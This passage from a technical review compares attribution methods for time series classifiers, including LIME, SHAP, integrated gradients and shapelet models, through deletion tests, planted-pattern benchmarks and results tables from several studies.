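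The conflict is much smaller on heartbeats, but it does not disappear, contrary to what Menadjiev and colleagues report. GRAIL still leads integrated gradients by 0.83 to 0.52 with generated values and trails it by 0.37 to 0.43 with the others.

### Scores that depend on the class

An average over all series can hide a test that works for only one class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in four UCR datasets (FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices). They explained a residual network and an InceptionTime network with five methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and feature occlusion, a form of feature ablation. They computed degradation scores with six common kinds of replacement and a range of constants.

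On FordB, when InceptionTime was the classifier and values were replaced with a local average, the better methods had clearly positive scores for many series in class 1, but scores in class 0 clustered around zero. Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with a particular class. If a network labels nearly flat series as class 0, flattening parts of a class 0 series won't change its label, so even a perfect explanation would score about zero.

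To make such differences visible, they subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes,

adjusted score = average − α × ½ |score of class 1 − score of class 0|,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average is a respectable 0.5, but with α = 1 the adjusted score is 0. With two equally large classes and α = 1, the formula always returns the lower of the two class scores.

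On FordA, with InceptionTime and zeros as the replacement values, integrated gradients averaged 0.173 but had an adjusted score of 0.000, so one class must have scored about 0.35 and the other zero. Replacement strategies with high averages often had the largest gaps between classes. The sign of an average could also depend on the replacement. For the residual network on Wafer, integrated gradients scored 0.198 when values were replaced with a local average and −0.105 when they were replaced with noise.

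These datasets can't show whether the explanations were actually worse for one class, because nobody knows which points are relevant. To address this, Baer and colleagues used eight synthetic datasets that contain plateaus, pulses, sine waves or rising trends. In four, the pattern is twice as tall in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long. They explained the same two kinds of network with gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion.

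The precision–recall scores were higher for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets. The deletion test favoured class 0 on six. For individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a good deletion score said little about whether the explanation had found the pattern. The contradiction is clear for feature occlusion on the residual network, when the classes differ in the height of a sine wave:

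| Test | Class 0 (low wave) | Class 1 (high wave) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected precision–recall score | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Degradation score, zeros | 0.56 | 0.23 |

However, the reversal comes mainly from one network. Averaged over the three methods and both kinds of replacement, the residual network's deletion scores favoured class 0 on all six datasets with pulses, waves or trends. InceptionTime's scores favoured class 1 on five of the eight datasets. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on how the network responds to altered series, which fits the suspicion about learned associations.

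The precision–recall scores may also underrate some faithful explanations for class 0. Both classes contain the same shape, so a network may recognise class 0 by the absence of a taller or longer pattern. A faithful explanation need not then highlight the small pattern that is present.

### Proposed remedies

Reporting scores separately for each class is the simplest remedy and needs no further computation. For real data, Baer and colleagues also suggest testing each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. In *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa did something similar when comparing LIME and SHAP on heartbeats from ECG5000. They moved each series towards a prototype, a typical series from either its own class or the opposite one. They preferred prototype-based replacements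 because these separated the explanation methods more distinctly, but a test can do that and still rank the methods in the wrong order.

Šimić and colleagues use 23 kinds of replacement and give more weight to those that suit the dataset and classifier. Their Consistency-Magnitude-Index combines a degradation score with a measure of how consistently a method separates important from unimportant points across the dataset. The degradation score gives more weight to the earliest replacements, where a good ranking should make the most difference. The consistency measure distinguishes a method that scores 0.4 on every series from one that scores 0.8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. No replacement and no explanation method was best for all the networks and datasets they tested. AMEE, the framework in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, also combines several replacements.

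Combining replacements helps only if they fail in different cases. On FordA, integrated gradients for InceptionTime had an adjusted score of at most 0.001 with each of the six common replacements, so averaging all six would still leave one class practically untested.

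## What direct comparisons of the methods have found

The rankings in this section are based on planted patterns, deletion tests or both, so they have the same weaknesses as those tests. Two of the largest benchmarks also omit LIME, and shapelet models have hardly been tested alongside the other methods.

### The right time step but the wrong channel

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tests ten explanation methods, including integrated gradients and three relatives of SHAP but not LIME. The classifiers are LSTMs, transformers and temporal convolutional networks, which are convolutional networks for long sequences. The 70 artificial datasets combine ten ways of placing a signal with seven kinds of background, and each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most datasets, the signal adds 1 to a block of values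 in one class and subtracts 1 in the other. The main results cover only networks with accuracy above 95%.

Many methods found the informative time steps but gave high scores to almost every channel at those steps. For a patient with 50 sensors, such an explanation would show when something happened but not which sensor recorded it. Precision and recall varied more between network architectures than between explanation methods, and no method was clearly ahead. For the LSTM, deleting the points that a method ranked highest lowered accuracy about as fast as deleting random points.

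In most cases, the methods that produced the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. Unrealistic replacement values probably did not cause this, because Ismail and colleagues drew the replacements from the known background process.

The maps became readable when an ordinary image network processed the same table of values, or when Ismail and colleagues rearranged the table into a series with one channel. They conclude that the methods fail when one map has to separate both times and channels, though they leave the mathematical reason open. Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores the two separately and works with any method that produces a map:

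1. Set all channels to zero at one time step, compute a new map and add up the absolute changes in all attributions. This sum is the step's time score. Repeat for every time step.
2. Keep only the time steps whose score exceeds a threshold.
3. At each of these steps, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way to get a channel score.
4. Multiply the time score by the channel score. All points at the other time steps get zero.

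Suppose three time steps have time scores of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.3. With a threshold of 1, only the second remains. If its two channels score 1.5 and 0.1, their final attributions are 3.0 and 0.2, so the map now separates them clearly.

The third step of the published algorithm is ambiguous because the text describes setting the channel to zero at one time step, while the formula sets it to zero for the whole series. A channel score computed from the whole series is the same at every time step, so the map couldn't show that one channel matters early and another late.

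With plain gradients on the convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.33 to 0.40 when the signal was always in the same place, and from 0.23 to 0.34 when it moved. DeepSHAP without rescaling scored 0.34 and 0.29 in the same two cases. Even the rescaled maps were far from accurate, and rescaling takes much more computation. If ten of 50 time steps pass the threshold, it needs 1 + 50 + 10 × 50 = 551 maps instead of one. It also loses the signs of the attributions because it adds up absolute changes.

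### Networks trained to tolerate gaps

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that a network can recognise the signal in the 2020 datasets from a static property such as the mean, without learning any dependence over time. The network may also need only part of the signal. This could explain low recall, but not why uninformative channels received high scores.

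Turbé and colleagues developed InterpretTime, a deletion test for which the network is specially trained. During training, random noise replaces up to 80% of a series in blocks of one to seven points. The test uses the same kind of noise, so altered series are no longer new to the network. Papadeas and colleagues applied the test to SHAP without this training. The main score is the area under the curve of the fall in probability, so higher is better.

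They tested six methods on three networks and three datasets: artificial series, FordA and electrocardiograms. The table averages the published scores over the datasets.

| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
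| DeepLIFT | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Random ranking | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The exception was the convolutional network on electrocardiograms, where DeepSHAP led. On a second score, which also measures whether the lowest-ranked points are unimportant, DeepSHAP did best for the convolutional network on all three datasets. Integrated gradients always came second for the recurrent network, and it needs much less computation than Shapley value sampling.

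KernelSHAP did no better than chance, even though it estimates the same quantity as Shapley sampling, the best-performing method. This is probably because it used too few samples. Shapley sampling needs one query per point for even a single random order, whereas KernelSHAP can return an answer from far fewer masks than there are points, which is too few for its regression to separate the points' effects. The result is therefore a reason for caution about running KernelSHAP on hundreds of single points, but it doesn't extend to running it on ten segments.

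InterpretTime also checks whether the sizes of the attributions are right. If noise replaces the points that hold 10% of the positive attribution, the output should fall by a corresponding amount. It didn't fall as expected for any of the six methods. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the attributions work better for ranking points than for measuring each point's share of the prediction. Completeness doesn't prevent this problem because it fixes only the sum of the attributions.

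Turbé and colleagues' medical example concerns right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction. For a transformer, Shapley value sampling marked one compact region, which matches a feature that cardiologists use for this diagnosis, while KernelSHAP's marks were scattered. The Shapley value sampling explanation also showed that the network relied almost entirely on one lead (one of the recording's channels), although doctors use criteria from other leads too. This is a useful finding about the network. The match with medical knowledge is weaker evidence about how the network works, since Turbé and colleagues warn against assuming that a network uses the same features as an expert.

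Training with noise removes much of the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but not all of it. The training noise falls at random, while the test adds noise to the points that an explanation selects, which may form much longer blocks. Training with noise also produces a different network, so the ranking may not hold for a classifier already in use that was trained without it.

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) extended the comparison to 20 public datasets, using the same six methods and kinds of network. DeepSHAP did best for convolutional networks, and Shapley value sampling did best for the other two kinds. KernelSHAP ranked last on every dataset. The two studies have authors in common and use the same test, so their agreement shows that the ranking holds across datasets but doesn't show whether it would hold under a different test.

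### A committee of classifiers as judge

AMEE, the framework in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, includes LIME and lets several classifiers judge each explanation. The committee can include a nearest-neighbour classifier, ROCKET, a residual network and two classifiers that convert series into symbolic words. Any candidate that is too inaccurate on a dataset drops out. The procedure has four steps:

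1. Replace a growing share of each test series, starting with the points that the explanation ranks highest. Do this with four kinds of replacement: a mean or normal noise, computed either for each time step or for the whole dataset.
2. Measure each committee member's accuracy at every stage and compute the area under the curve. A smaller area means a more informative explanation.
3. For each pair of classifier and replacement, rescale the areas so that the best explanation gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
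4. Average over all pairs, rescale again and subtract the result from 1. This gives the "explanation power", which is 1 for the best explanation and 0 for the worst.

The next table compares explanation power on 15 real and 10 artificial datasets. The last column gives the F1 score for how well each explanation identified the planted signal. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect match. The averages for the artificial data come from the published scores for the individual datasets. MrSEQL is one of the classifiers that use symbolic words.

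| Explanation | Power, real data | Power, artificial data | F1 for the planted signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP for ROCKET | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| SHAP for MrSEQL | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients for a residual network | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| GradientSHAP for a residual network | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| LIME for MrSEQL | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| LIME for ROCKET | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
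| Random | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

SHAP beat LIME for both classifiers in all three columns. This is the clearest comparison of the two methods, because they explained the same classifiers. However, the SHAP values came from *timeXplain* and the LIME values from LIME's original software, which may have had to separate many more parts of each series. If so, some of LIME's deficit would come from how the series were divided rather than from the method.

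SHAP's lead over the gradient methods is harder to interpret, because those methods explained a different classifier. On the artificial data, integrated gradients did almost as well as SHAP applied to ROCKET and much better than SHAP applied to MrSEQL. So the choice of classifier can change the result as much as the choice of explanation method.

Some methods also failed on individual datasets, which the averages don't show. LIME for ROCKET and integrated gradients each scored below the random explanation on five of the 15 real datasets, and SHAP for ROCKET on one. On GunPoint, integrated gradients was best and LIME for ROCKET was worst.

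The repeated rescaling removes information about the size of the differences between methods. Methods with areas of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 receive the same explanation powers (1, 0.5 and 0) as methods with areas of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, so a method can have a high explanation power when it is only slightly better than the others.

AMEE also doesn't measure how faithful an explanation is to a single classifier. Suppose ROCKET relies on a faint hum that the other classifiers in the committee don't use. A faithful explanation of ROCKET would highlight the hum, but it would score poorly because deleting the hum would hardly affect the other classifiers. AMEE is better suited to finding where a dataset holds information about the classes than to checking how one classifier uses it.

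The committee protects against a bad judge. One dataset contains recordings of jumps, some correct, some with bent knees and some with a stumble on landing. A residual network classified 92% of them correctly, but if it had been the only judge, the random explanation would have ranked first. Using several kinds of replacement also helped. On the hardest artificial dataset, the true answer ranked sixth with one kind of replacement and first with all four.

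### Built-in against post-hoc attributions

AMEE includes one direct test of whether built-in explanations are better. MrSEQL gives each symbolic word a weight, and adding these up at each time point gives a map without a separate explanation method. On the real data, this map had a power of 0.31, lower than the random explanation's and less than half of SHAP's 0.73 for the same classifier. Although the map comes from the classifier's own weights, reducing many overlapping words to one number per point loses a lot of information, and the method also discards the signs of the weights.

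*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result with a network designed for explanation. The network slides a window along the series and, at each position, computes learned features with a convolution and counts how many values fall into each of several ranges. It multiplies the features by the counts, adds up the products over all windows and passes the sums to a linear layer, so each window's contribution to each class score can be calculated exactly.

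The published attributions are rescaled versions of these contributions. For each of its many sums, TimeSliver divides every window's contribution by the largest contribution to that sum. Suppose two sums have the same weight in the final layer. One window adds 4 to the first sum, another adds 0.1 to the second, and no other window contributes. The two contributions differ by a factor of 40, but both windows get the same score after the division. Pandey and colleagues rescale the contributions to prevent large but irrelevant values from dominating, but the attributions then no longer show how much each window added to the prediction.

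Pandey and colleagues compared TimeSliver with 12 other methods. The first column below gives the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over four artificial datasets. The other columns come from a retraining test. The researchers kept only the top-ranked points, set the rest to zero, trained new networks on the result and measured their accuracy. They repeated this while keeping a growing share of the points. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share kept, with a maximum of 100.

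| Method | Artificial data | Animal sounds | Sleep recordings | FordA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 0.96 | 74.3 | 84.0 | 93.9 |
| TimeX++ | 0.79 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 63.7 | 83.2 | 93.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.50 | 69.5 | 63.8 | 78.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.26 | 72.3 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Random | 0.22 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 73.9 |

TimeSliver scored highest on every dataset, but it barely beat integrated gradients on sleep recordings and FordA. On animal sounds, integrated gradients did worse than random. LIME and KernelSHAP were close to chance on the artificial data. LIMESegment ran on only one of the artificial datasets, where it scored 0.76 against LIME's 0.26. This suggests that segments matter a great deal for this family of methods.

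LIME's result on FordA needs checking because it is identical to KernelSHAP's result on the sleep recordings, including the standard deviation. A second score is also identical between the two, so one set of results was probably copied by mistake.

Pandey and colleagues also tested the methods on different classifiers. They applied integrated gradients, LIME and the SHAP variants to a convolutional network, while TimeSliver's attributions were for its own predictions. TimeSliver's lead on the artificial data may mean that its attributions are more faithful, that it relies more fully on the planted patterns than the convolutional network does, or both.

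Another problem with retraining is that the positions of the zeros can reveal the class, as they could in INSHAPE. The scores give some reason to suspect that this happened. On FordA, the figures for TimeSliver imply that the new networks averaged nearly 99% accuracy once they had at least a fifth of the points. On the sleep recordings, accuracy fell sharply when the last points were restored. Pandey and colleagues attribute this fall to points that oppose the prediction, but it would also be expected if the networks had been using the pattern of zeros to identify the class.

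The accuracy comparison included shapelet models, but the tests of attributions did not. Pandey and colleagues consider these models hard to benchmark and better suited to qualitative assessment. The other benchmarks above don't score them either, so most evidence about them comes from separate studies, such as those of INSHAPE and ShapeX.

### How far explanations agree

Two methods that explain the same prediction of the same network often highlight different points. Turbé and colleagues show four clearly different attribution maps for one electrocardiogram. Some disagreement is legitimate, since methods with different reference values measure different things. But KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same values, so large differences between their maps point to estimation error.

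A method can also work well for one series and badly for the next. Wei and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 15% of points in an artificial dataset. With DeepSHAP's ranking, the score fell by 0.66 on average, but it hardly fell for two of the four series they show. In those two, the selected points were scattered over the whole series instead of lying on the decisive pattern. A doctor therefore can't tell from the average whether the explanation for a single patient is reliable.

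Wei and colleagues therefore measure the shape of the distribution of these falls. A method scores well on skewness if most series show a large fall and only a few show a small one, and well on kurtosis if the results cluster tightly. Kurtosis can mislead when used alone. In one experiment, KernelSHAP scored high on it because it failed consistently, with falls clustered near zero. The size of the fall also depends on the classifier's initial confidence, which has nothing to do with the explanation.

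Balestra and colleagues also ran their test on integrated gradients, using shifted series surrounded by noise. For an LSTM, the method's rankings with the series in different positions agreed well, with Kendall's τ from 0.77 to 0.95 across the five datasets. The rankings agreed much less for a convolutional network (0.05 to 0.19) and a transformer (0.03 to 0.32).

A method's ability to find the relevant region was separate from how well its rankings agreed between windows. Balestra and colleagues counted how many of the top-ranked values lay in the real series rather than the surrounding noise, where chance would give about 15% in the series. For the transformer, feature ablation placed 71% to 96% of them in the series, but its ranking of the points within the series changed almost at random from one position to the next. Integrated gradients placed only 17% to 39% in the series. The published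 figures for the middle and bottom positions are identical in every row, so one column may be a copy of the other.

In a further experiment, Balestra and colleagues swapped the channel that held the real series with a channel of noise and trained new networks on the swapped data. The attributions should have moved with the series, but for the convolutional network and the transformer they often did not. Retraining may explain part of this disagreement, because two networks can use different points even when they learn from the same data. Training twice without a swap would have shown how much disagreement retraining causes on its own.

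### Choosing an explanation for each series

If the best method varies from series to series, one solution is to choose a method for each one. *Unified Time Series Explanations via Amortized Optimization and Instance-level Multi-Expert Knowledge Distillation* (2026) introduces XMA, which first runs several explanation methods on each training series and keeps the map with the best combined score for faithfulness and robustness. It then trains a network to reproduce the selected maps and to improve on them by optimising the same two qualities directly. For a new series, the network produces a map almost instantly, hundreds of times faster than previous approaches. A final step turns scores for single points into continuous segments without changing the faithfulness score.

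XMA had the highest area under the precision–recall curve on four artificial datasets and on electrocardiograms with regions verified by cardiologists. It was the most faithful on seven of 11 multivariate datasets from the UEA archive and the most robust on eight.

The results on marked regions are the stronger evidence, because XMA doesn't optimise for them. It does optimise for faithfulness and robustness, so it should lead on those scores, but it still lost on faithfulness in four datasets and on robustness in three. Any bias in the faithfulness test also enters the training. If the test works for only one class, as Baer and colleagues found with some replacement values, XMA would have little basis for choosing a map for the other class. XMA is fast because its network has learned to predict explanations, but that network may fail on a series unlike those it learned from.

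### Do explanations help with a task?

Explanations can also be judged by whether they help with another task. In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) use them to choose which data to give a slow classifier. Their method, drXAI, trains Hydra, a fast classifier that uses random kernels, and explains a sample of its predictions. It then averages the attributions across the sample, keeps the highest-scoring channels or stretches of time, and trains the slower classifier on them. For long series, it scores 20 equal windows instead of single points, a technique from the group's 2024 work on making explanations actionable.

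drXAI keeps a channel only if it passes a cutoff on two scores, the absolute value of its average attribution and the average of its attributions' absolute values. For each score, drXAI ranks the channels, finds the point where the curve flattens out, and drops every channel after it. A channel with attributions of +0.5 and −0.5 in two series scores 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so it would fail because its role is inconsistent.

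The choice of reference values mattered a lot on an artificial dataset with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels, where Serramazza and colleagues used either zeros or the average of the class averages.

| Selection method | Informative channels kept | Uninformative channels kept | Accuracy of later classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation, class averages | 19 | 0 | 0.735 |
| SHAP, class averages | 9 | 0 | 0.658 |
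| Feature ablation, zeros | 4 | 0 | 0.586 |
| SHAP, zeros | 2 | 0 | 0.555 |
| ECP, which compares class averages directly | 12 | 17 | 0.634 |

No version of drXAI kept an uninformative channel, so the explanations contained useful information. Feature ablation, the simpler method, beat SHAP here, but this doesn't show that it ranked the channels better. SHAP may have ranked all 20 informative channels first, and the cut-off rule then discarded 11 of them. On an artificial series of 20,000 points, SHAP with class averages did best, keeping exactly the 10,000 relevant points.

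On four real multivariate datasets and three classifiers, channel selection using SHAP with class averages discarded 82% of the channels. Average accuracy was 0.692, compared with 0.665 on the full data, but the difference was not statistically significant. Selection using ECP gave slightly higher accuracy, 0.697, but discarded only 65% of the channels. On five datasets of long univariate series, selection using feature ablation with class averages discarded 80% of the time points and kept accuracy close to that on the full data. A transformer that ran out of memory on one of these datasets could be trained on the reduced version.

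This practical benefit doesn't depend on a deletion test. But it concerns averages over many series, and the classifier that benefits is not the one being explained. A method can therefore select good channels for a dataset and still explain single predictions poorly.

Selecting channels also doesn't involve a human reader. In the comparisons by Turbé and colleagues and in AMEE, experts provide knowledge to check the maps against, but they don't use the maps to make decisions. A controlled study could test whether the maps help people decide. For example, it could show cardiologists heartbeats with the classifier's label, either alone, with a real map or with a random one, and count how often each group notices a wrong label. The random map is essential because any coloured stretch might make readers look more carefully or trust the label more. A high score in a deletion test can't replace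 this experiment, because the test only measures how the classifier reacts to altered series.

### The four methods side by side

| | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Shapelet models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs; some variants need gradients, layers or trees | Gradients | The model itself, which has to be a shapelet model |
| **Cost of one explanation** | One query per mask, often a thousand or more, and a regression | One query per part for each random order, or all 2ᵈ combinations of d parts for exact values | One gradient per step, usually 20 to 300 | Almost nothing beyond the prediction; finding the shapelets is the main cost |
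| **Unit** | Segments or time points | Segments or time points | Every time point in every channel | Short patterns and the stretches they match |
| **Sign** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed if the model gives patterns class weights; distances alone have no sign |
| **Scope** | One prediction | One prediction; averages can rank channels for a dataset | One prediction | One prediction and whole classes |
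| **Typical failure** | Too few samples for the number of parts, so the ranking is close to random | Attributions that depend on unrealistic mixtures of kept and replaced parts | No credit for evidence where the series equals the reference | A few plotted patterns that leave out most of the decision |
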